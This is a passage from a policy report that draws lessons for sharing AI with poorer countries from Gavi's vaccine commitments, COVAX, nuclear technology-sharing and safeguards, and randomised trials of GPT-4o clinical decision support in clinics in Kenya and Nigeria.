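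The evidence that such a promise can lead to a new product is much weaker. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines when the scheme began. Only one further vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in the first decade, and donors had also funded its development directly. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion.

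### Did donors pay too much?

Critics argued that $3.50 was well above the cost of making a dose. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), the medicines campaign of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, credits the commitment with expanding supply but concludes that it did not meet all its objectives. Later prices partly support the critics. GSK and Pfizer kept selling at $2.90, and the Serum Institute reportedly offered its vaccine at $2. At 160 million doses a year, the difference between $3.50 and $2 comes to $240 million a year.

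Kremer and colleagues reply that donors should consider the lowest price at which a company would take part, rather than its production cost. That price may be higher than the production cost because the company has to pay for its factory and fears that richer customers will demand the same discount. Donors do not know this price in advance, and children die if the offer is too low, whereas a slightly high offer only wastes some money. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse $2.

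The 4% figure depends on what else the donors could have bought. The calculation assumes that they would have spent the savings on programmes that only just met the WHO's standard for "highly cost effective", which is a year of healthy life for no more than the average annual income per head. The pneumococcal programme cost only $83 per healthy year. If other programmes nearly that cheap were short of money, donors could reasonably have taken a much bigger risk to get a lower price. Kremer and colleagues think at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50, so donors probably overpaid, although the vaccine was still a bargain at that price.

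### COVAX in 2021

In 2020 Gavi, the WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. COVAX would order from many developers at once to spread the risk that any one vaccine failed. It would then share out the doses by population until each country had enough for a fifth of its people. MSF Access Campaign's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* noted how heavily the plan drew on the pneumococcal scheme and called for a closer look at that scheme's faults.

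COVAX aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half that number, reaching one billion in mid-January 2022. Around the new year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Rich countries had gone to the manufacturers before COVAX did. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine still in trials, and it eventually ordered $29.2 billion worth of COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of 2020, COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer economies. It could not sign large contracts until donors paid, and by then other buyers had reserved most of the early production. Several of those buyers were also COVAX members, including Canada, which had ordered several doses per inhabitant and took more from COVAX.

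Governments then restricted vaccine exports. The European Union began requiring permits, and Italy used the rule to block a shipment to Australia. India's restrictions hurt COVAX far more, because COVAX was counting on the Serum Institute for much of its early supply and had no other supplier of comparable size. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back the institute's doses for use at home, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November.

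Donated doses filled part of the gap, but many came late in the year and close to their expiry date. A health ministry needs weeks to move vaccines to rural clinics and tell people to come. UNICEF reported that poorer countries had turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because of short shelf life. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses that month. COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, but many arrived after the worst waves of the disease had passed and demand had fallen.

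### Gavi's funding since 2025

Gavi wanted $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. Reuters' *Global vaccine group Gavi secures $9 billion after funding summit* (2025) reported that the $9 billion secured in June 2025 included no American pledge. On the day of the announcement, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, said the United States would stop funding Gavi, which he accused, without giving evidence, of ignoring vaccine safety. The United States had provided about 13% of Gavi's money, or some $300 million a year.

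Gavi's board cut its spending plan to $10 billion in July 2025. Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026) shows that its funding included a one-time $1.6 billion in unspent pandemic vaccine funds that donors agreed to redirect. The United States also lost its board seat. Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding* explains that donors divide their seats according to what each has committed.

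In January 2026, Reuters' *US conditions funding to global vaccine group on dropping mercury-based preservative* (2026) reported that the US would fund Gavi only if it phased out vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that Kennedy and anti-vaccine groups link to autism. Many studies have found no such link. Thimerosal keeps germs out of multi-dose vials, which are cheaper than single-dose ones, and about 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain it. The administration released $600 million in July, two months before the money would have expired. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*, reports that Gavi agreed to work towards replacing thimerosal, subject to its board's approval and to cost, supply and demand from countries. Gavi's budget is now $10.2 billion.

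A donor that supplied about an eighth of the money was thus able to influence which vaccines Gavi buys with all of it. An AI fund would be open to the same pressure. For instance, a government might contribute only if the fund agreed to buy models from that country's companies.

### An invented example: a health assistant in a small language

Suppose 20 million people (an invented number) speak a language that current models handle badly. A company could build a spoken health assistant for them.

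Recording speech, training the model and testing its advice with local nurses would cost $6 million. Each use would then cost the company 2 cents in computing, and the health ministry could pay 3 cents. If a tenth of speakers used the assistant ten times a year, there would be 100 million uses over five years. At one cent per use, the company would earn back only $1 million of the $6 million, so it would not build the assistant.

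Now a fund promises to add 7 cents for each of the first 100 million uses, so the company earns 8 cents on each of them after computing costs. In return for the bonus, the company agrees to keep charging the ministry 3 cents per use after the bonus runs out. The table excludes interest and covers only the first five years.

| Case | Uses | Earned after computing costs | After $6m for development |
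|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 100m | $1m | Loses $5m |
| Promise, use as expected | 100m | $8m | Gains $2m |
| Promise, half the expected use | 50m | $4m | Loses $2m |
| Promise, two companies build and split the users | 50m each | $4m each | Each loses $2m |
| Promise, a free rival takes all users after two years | 40m | $3.2m | Loses $2.8m |

The company breaks even at 75 million uses, which requires 7.5% of speakers to use the assistant regularly. If donors might withdraw after the company has spent its $6 million, the fund's promise makes development worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of payment is above about 71%. The company might not be that confident in a fund whose largest donors can freeze their contributions for a year, unless the fund held the cash before development began.

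The promise can also waste money. If better general models cut the development cost to $800,000, the company would build the assistant for the ministry's 3 cents alone, and the fund would be giving it $7 million for nothing. The overpayment dispute was about the same problem, but costs change much faster in this market.

Paying per use also lets a company bill for fake use, a problem Gavi hardly has because clinics can count vaccine doses. A company could write a program that asks its own assistant questions, at a cost of 2 cents each, and bill the fund 7 cents for each one. The ministry's share of the price offers some protection, because officials who pay 3 cents per use have a reason to check the bill. Kremer and colleagues value such co-payments because they stop donors from paying for a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants.

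### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies and vaccine manufacturers neglect poor customers for much the same reason, so an advance market commitment could suit AI too, particularly where the main task is adapting an existing product. Adding a language to a capable model is more like the pneumococcal case than like inventing a malaria vaccine.

An AI fund would face a different kind of shortage, though. In 2021 a vaccine dose that went to Canada could not go to Ghana, and new factories took months to build. Serving one more user of a trained model takes a little computing time, so the fund would have less need to pay for capacity and could spend more on language data, testing and staff training. It would also have less bargaining power than Gavi, because the poorest countries would account for a very small part of a leading AI company's sales. Gavi helps vaccinate more than half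 the world's children, so no manufacturer of childhood vaccines can ignore it.

Ten-year contracts would also make little sense for AI. A ministry can still rely on the results of trials that a vaccine passed in 2010, but an AI provider may replace its model several times a year. Each new version can give different advice, so the fund would have to keep paying for tests. It would need either short contracts or ones that set a performance standard for the assistant without specifying the model.

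Gavi's experience also offers little guidance on misuse. Nobody can turn a dose of pneumococcal vaccine into a weapon, so Gavi can send it to any government that will store it properly, and its list of eligible countries includes North Korea, Syria and Afghanistan. An AI fund could be almost as open with a narrow health assistant that runs on the provider's servers. For general-purpose models, it would have to decide which governments and users to trust.

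COVAX is the more useful precedent for the risk of depending on a supplier. Its main supplier was willing to deliver, but the supplier's government stopped it. Governments can stop AI companies in the same way, as the United States showed in June 2026. The effect on users is more abrupt with AI, because a clinic loses a hosted assistant the day the provider switches it off, while a vaccinated child stays protected after exports stop. An AI fund could reduce this risk by contracting with suppliers in several countries and paying for a fallback model that clinics can run themselves.

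## Sharing nuclear technology in exchange for inspections

Equipment used for nuclear power can also help make a bomb, a problem Gavi never faced. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors, and the same plants can raise it to the roughly 90% that a weapon usually needs. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel.

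### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, a committee advising the US State Department, under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, looked for a way to control nuclear technology. Its members did not trust inspection alone. If governments ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to catch small thefts by people who were authorized to handle the material.

The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those in its territory.

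Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already developing its own bomb, wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. It also objected to foreign inspectors, and to losing its veto in an organisation where the Americans could usually count on a majority. A UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

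*International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this history that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence. That support did not settle who would disarm first. The country in the lead wanted to stay ahead until it could trust the others, and its main rival would not promise to stay behind. Ho and colleagues took the Authority as a precedent for the Frontier AI Collaborative. The Collaborative would avoid this dispute if it only bought access to models, because no developer would be asked to hand over its technology, but it would face the dispute again if it tried to own the most dangerous systems.

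### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear technology and check that nobody used it for weapons. Most of the help, however, went directly from one government to another. The United States, for example, gave Iran a research reactor in the 1960s, along with weapons-grade uranium to run it.

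At first, inspection safeguards usually covered only the equipment or material that a supplier had provided. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament, a promise that many other members think they have broken.

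Safeguards work like an audit. A government reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where the material moves. Inspectors then weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. The IAEA designs its checks around the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. This works well for material that a government has declared. But Iraq hid a large weapons programme at undeclared sites until its defeat in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an optional additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

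A country may also legally build an enrichment plant, let inspectors in, and later leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran stayed in the treaty, enriched uranium almost to weapons grade and denied wanting a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, deplores that strategy in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, but does not endorse American and Israeli claims that an Iranian bomb was imminent. Inspectors can measure uranium far more reliably than they can judge how a government intends to use it.

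In 1963 President Kennedy feared that the number of nuclear-armed states would grow sharply within a decade, but today there are nine. About 31 countries have at some time had the means to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Treaties are only part of the reason so few of them have nuclear weapons, since many rely on an ally's for protection.

### India's test in 1974

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect it. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS.

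The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation in 1976. By then India had the reactor, the separation plant and the scientists, and it kept running CIRUS until 2010.

The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States began requiring customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the Group adopted the same rule in 1992. But in 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to sell India nuclear fuel and reactor parts, even though India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty.

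Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, thinks this deal was typical of how suppliers behave. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he found that governments mostly supply nuclear technology to allies and to their enemies' enemies. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive it, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. If an AI partnership favoured its largest members' friends in the same way, countries that had kept to its rules would have reason to feel cheated.

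### Does civilian help spread weapons?

For his article *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that countries receiving such help are more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they face a security threat. This held even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that aid creates experts and equipment, which make building a bomb easier and more tempting.

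In the thesis, Fuhrmann used a survival model, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how quickly countries start weapons programmes. After allowing for income, industry, alliances and conflict, each additional agreement was associated with an 11% higher rate of starting a programme and a 12% higher rate of acquiring a bomb. With a different list of weapons programmes, the figures were 12% and 8%.

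Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when by the thesis's dating it began a weapons programme. In this kind of model the 11% increases from each additional agreement multiply, so eight of them raised Argentina's rate of starting a programme by about 130%. Fuhrmann gives 88%, which is eight times 11%. The starting rate is low, however, and other factors matter far more. Having a long-standing rival raised the rate by 868%, and passing a threshold of industrial capacity raised it by 325%.

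A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements first, so part of the link may arise because weapons ambitions lead to agreements. The finding that suppliers often help countries with weapons programmes makes this harder to dismiss. In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to the article. Kroenig's own research concerns particularly sensitive kinds of help: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. In Fuhrmann's models, countries that received such help were more likely to acquire a bomb, but the evidence that it led them to start a weapons programme was weak.

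International aid may carry a similar risk. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) cites a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that links the IAEA's technical aid on the fuel cycle, which includes mining, enrichment and the handling of used fuel, to a higher likelihood of weapons programmes. Much of the agency's other aid is for uses such as cancer treatment and pest control, which don't help a country build a bomb.

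Miller himself disputes the link between nuclear power and weapons. He looked at power reactors rather than signed agreements, and asked whether countries with reactors were more likely to start weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Each observation is a country-year, meaning one country in one year. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and rounded.

| Power reactors | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
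|---|---|---|---|
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

Whether nuclear power looks dangerous in these raw figures depends on about three weapons programmes that began while a reactor was under construction. One was in Iran, where the reactor project had stopped when the weapons programme began. Miller then ran nine statistical models, most with controls for wealth and industry or for politics and security. In seven, countries with nuclear power programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher in countries with nuclear power, but industrial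 capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

Having a power programme made little difference to success either. Four of the nine countries that had a power programme while seeking the bomb got it, compared with three of the eight that didn't. Counting North Korea as having had a power programme changes the rates to 50% and 29%. Miller acknowledges that with so few cases his tests could easily miss a real effect, so they are better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

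He suggests two reasons why nuclear power programmes do less harm than people feared. The first is that they attract attention, because a country that buys reactors deals with foreign firms, admits inspectors and gives intelligence agencies something to watch. Israel, North Korea and Syria all built secret facilities without a power programme. The second is that a power programme makes sanctions more painful. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the 31 could lose electricity if foreign suppliers stopped selling to them.

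Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor, so they gained some knowledge but not the dependence on imported fuel that Miller describes. CIRUS was a research reactor, a type Miller deliberately leaves out of his measure. Help seems safest when it leaves the recipient easy to monitor and in need of further supplies, and most dangerous when it provides the means to make its own bomb material. The United States acted on roughly this view in the 1970s when it blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, while the trade in reactors continued.

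### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country that depends on imported nuclear fuel may worry that its suppliers will cut it off in a political quarrel, which gives it a respectable reason to build an enrichment plant. The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to remove that reason. The bank stores up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for the first full load of one large reactor, at a metal works in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium, which it bought from a French company and a Kazakh one and received in late 2019.

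The fuel bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that governments contribute another $100 million. The United States gave about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The charity's contribution gave it no vote on who receives fuel, and the companies that supplied the uranium were ordinary contractors.

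The IAEA may sell to a member state that meets three conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its fuel supply, and it cannot get a replacement on the market or from another government.
2. It has an agreement placing all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards.
3. The IAEA has found no diversion of declared material and has no unresolved safeguards problem with the country.

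The buyer pays the market price for the uranium in advance so that the IAEA can replace the stock. The buyer may use the uranium only as reactor fuel and may not enrich it further.

Several developing countries suspected that once a fuel bank existed, rich countries would tell everyone else that they no longer needed enrichment plants and should give up the right to build them. The suspicion had some basis. In 2004, Bush had asked the main suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The proposal would have permanently split the treaty's members into those that could make fuel and those that had to buy it, but the suppliers could not agree on it. When the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, 28 members voted in favour, none voted against, and Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia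 and Venezuela abstained. The board had to make clear that countries using the bank would keep their right to make fuel themselves.

The bank is a form of insurance, so the fact that no country drew on it in its first years does not make it a failure. One reactor load would do little for a large nuclear industry in a long dispute, so the bank would be most useful to a country with one or two reactors.

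An AI partnership could copy the principle by keeping computing power and a licensed model in reserve in a neutral country, for clinics and schools to use if their supplier withdrew for political reasons. It would need to publish the eligibility rules in advance and leave decisions to a body that no single supplier controls. The partnership would also have to replace the model regularly, because uranium keeps for decades but an AI model can fall far behind in a year. Recipients might ask, as Brazil and South Africa did, whether the reserve was meant to discourage them from building their own models.

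### How AI differs from uranium

Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium and plutonium, so they can tell if eight kilograms of plutonium are missing. A thief can copy a model's weights without changing the original, so an auditor who finds every file in place still doesn't know how many copies exist elsewhere. Safeguards modeled on nuclear inspections therefore can't verify that a recipient has kept model weights to itself.

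An advantage of hosted access is that an AI provider can close an account in minutes, whereas Canada could not get the CIRUS reactor back from India. The table compares what the recipient keeps in each case.

| What the supplier shares | Can outsiders keep track of it? | What the recipient has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Yes, by weight | Power until the reactor needs refuelling |
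| A reactor | Yes | The reactor, as in India |
| Training | Hardly | The knowledge |
| Hosted access to a model | Yes, the provider can log each request | Nothing but its own data and past results |
| Model weights | No | Every copy |
| AI chips | Yes, with effort | The chips, until they wear out |

Hosted access is the item on this list most like reactor fuel. It keeps the recipient visible to the supplier and dependent on further supply, the two conditions that Miller thinks have restrained nuclear programmes. A supplier can cut off hosted access faster and with less effort than it can stop fuel shipments, which also makes this power easier to abuse. A country with a freshly fuelled reactor typically has a year or more to negotiate before it needs new fuel, far longer than a hospital that relies on a hosted model would have. In both fields, the threat of a cutoff weakens when the country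 can turn to another supplier, and Miller notes that America's position in the nuclear market has eroded.

The two technologies also differ in who might misuse them. Making a nuclear bomb takes the resources of a government, so the IAEA can concentrate on states and a limited number of sites. A criminal group could misuse AI, and inspecting the government of the country where it operates would not find it. Threatening to cut off AI access for the country's clinics would not deter the group either. The AI provider might notice the group's misuse, but only by monitoring millions of innocent users as well.

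AI has no equivalent of the distinction between uranium enriched to 5% for reactors and to 90% for weapons. That distinction offers less safety than it seems to, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done by the time uranium is fit for a reactor, but inspectors can at least measure how enriched a sample is. No one can place a general-purpose model on a similar scale, because its useful and harmful skills are largely the same.

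The closest AI equivalent of nuclear material is probably the chip. Belfield proposes reserving the most advanced chips for countries with certified AI regulation, and points out that the chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear equipment industry. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip an identity number, recording each change of owner and auditing a random sample. Inspectors could also send chips in a data centre a mathematical puzzle at unpredictable times, because a late answer might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run.

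Such a system could help show that nobody was secretly training a very large model. It would be much less useful against someone running a stolen or altered model, because running one takes far fewer chips.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries peaceful technology in return for giving up weapons, and a similar exchange might work between competitors in AI. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), use a mathematical model to examine this in a race between a leader and a laggard. Each gains from new technology, but some of the harm from deploying it falls on both. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

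Sharing knowledge can succeed where paying the laggard to stay out of the race would fail. A laggard that accepts money and stops research falls further behind every year, until it can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep it close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives both sides a reason to honor the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly, which is encouraging because AI is hard to inspect.

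However, when the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. A laggard that has almost caught up may prefer to try to win, and one that is far behind poses no threat worth removing. Most underserved societies are much too far behind to threaten anyone, so this argument gives the leading countries a reason to share AI with their closest rivals but very little reason to share it with poor countries.

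## AI in clinics in Kenya and Rwanda

Some companies and foundations already share AI with poor countries as aid, without asking for safety commitments in return. Their best-studied projects are in primary care clinics, where people first go when they are ill. In much of Africa, health workers who are not doctors examine patients, diagnose them and prescribe treatment in these clinics. Kenya relies on clinical officers, who have three years of college and one year of supervised practice, and often have no specialist to consult. A language model that checks their work could be useful even if it is worse than a good doctor.

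### Horizon 1000

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched a programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts their joint commitment at $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, but does not separate cash from the value of OpenAI's own services. GeekWire gives the figure as "up to" $50 million and lists the planned uses as patient intake, triage, referrals, follow-up and medical information in local languages. The launch came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the main American aid agency, according to Adegoke's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (2026).

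Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July, and allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed Horizon 1000 first. The partners do not appear to have published results from any clinic yet. Rwanda's national Health Intelligence Centre could help measure them. It opened in April 2025 and uses live health data and AI to improve services, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026).

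Published research in Rwanda is also at an early stage. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers and compared the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with those of local clinicians. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to record real consultations in two districts and judge whether a model could help. Studies like these can test whether a model gives good advice, but not whether patients recover sooner when a busy health worker receives it.

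The Gates Foundation has increased its funding, committing $1 billion in September 2026 to AI for health, education and small farmers, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). The best evidence on what the health funding might achieve comes from Nairobi.

### The 2025 study at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi and has kept electronic patient records since 2017. Its tool, AI Consult, works inside those records. When a clinical officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can choose whether to open. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but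 the officer still makes the decision. Staff don't write their own requests to the model, so they have little opportunity to misuse it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda randomly chose which clinical officers in each of 15 clinics got the tool. The trial ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The 57 officers with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. The paper's headline total of 39,849 visits is slightly more than the sum of the two. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then graded the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

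The table covers visits from 1 March, after staff had spent a month getting used to the tool. Korom and colleagues report the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The error rates are calculated from those two figures and rounded.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
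| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Even with the tool, about half the visits contained a treatment error, according to the doctors who graded them. When two doctors graded the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Their disagreement makes the absolute error rates uncertain, but it doesn't obviously favor either group.

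Penda called patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those seen by an AI-assisted clinician, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also hard to use as a measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had not (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because some people judge a visit by whether they are given medicine.

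The tool had much less effect in its first month, when staff had some initial training but no coaching. Treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where the software generated alerts but hid them. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked on unresolved alerts. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed near 40%. Engineers had also cut the tool's response time to under three seconds, so the drop cannot all be attributed to the coaching.

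OpenAI paid for the study, supplied seven of its 18 authors, selected the doctors who graded the records and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much a sponsor's interests can distort the results. The study's positive findings concern what clinicians wrote down, which is a bigger weakness than OpenAI's involvement.

### A randomised trial with patients' health as the outcome

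In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested nearly the same tool, again with GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which began four days after the first study ended. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no part in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

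The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the group without it. Michigan Public's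 *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds. The number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

This null result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from software that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The comparison group may also have been better than usual, because some of its members had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, in which users began to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared.

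The central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. At 4 cents per patient, the model would cost $8 for each failure avoided, which is very good value if the estimate is right. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, although the researchers chose to look at this only after the trial. Neither figure includes computers, software, training or staff time. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, while in the trial it took 11 minutes either way. Neither result is close to making care "twice as efficient", a hope for Horizon 1000 quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026).

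The Kenyan doctors rated the AI group's written diagnoses and treatment plans as better. But Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in several areas they had chosen in advance to examine closely, including high blood pressure, malnutrition in children and antibiotic use for fever.

### Better notes and better care

A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the notes more than the care, and a reviewer who sees only the notes will have trouble telling the difference. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to distinguish better notes from better care at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria.

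Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the patient from scratch and provided the actual treatment. Later the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also tested many of the patients for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection.

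The health workers reported that the tool helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were less than one percentage point better, a difference that could be due to chance. The revisions added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive.

Academic doctors also read the notes for 59 of the patients, whom they had never met. They judged that the AI had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined these patients found a drop of only four points, again too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. Treating it might prevent a stroke years later, as the academics believed, but a patient who came in with a cough might not take the pills, as the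 clinic doctors believed.

Kano differs from Nairobi in that its health workers have less clinical training than Kenya's clinical officers, and they knew that nobody would act on their plans, which may have made them less careful. The Kano result is still a good reason to suspect that the error reductions at Penda overstate the gain to patients.

Stronger models have appeared since these studies, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a snapshot of one version. Better advice should help, but the quality of advice may not be the main constraint. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the doctor's decisions, but its advice on drugs hardly changed.

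### Between the advice and the patient

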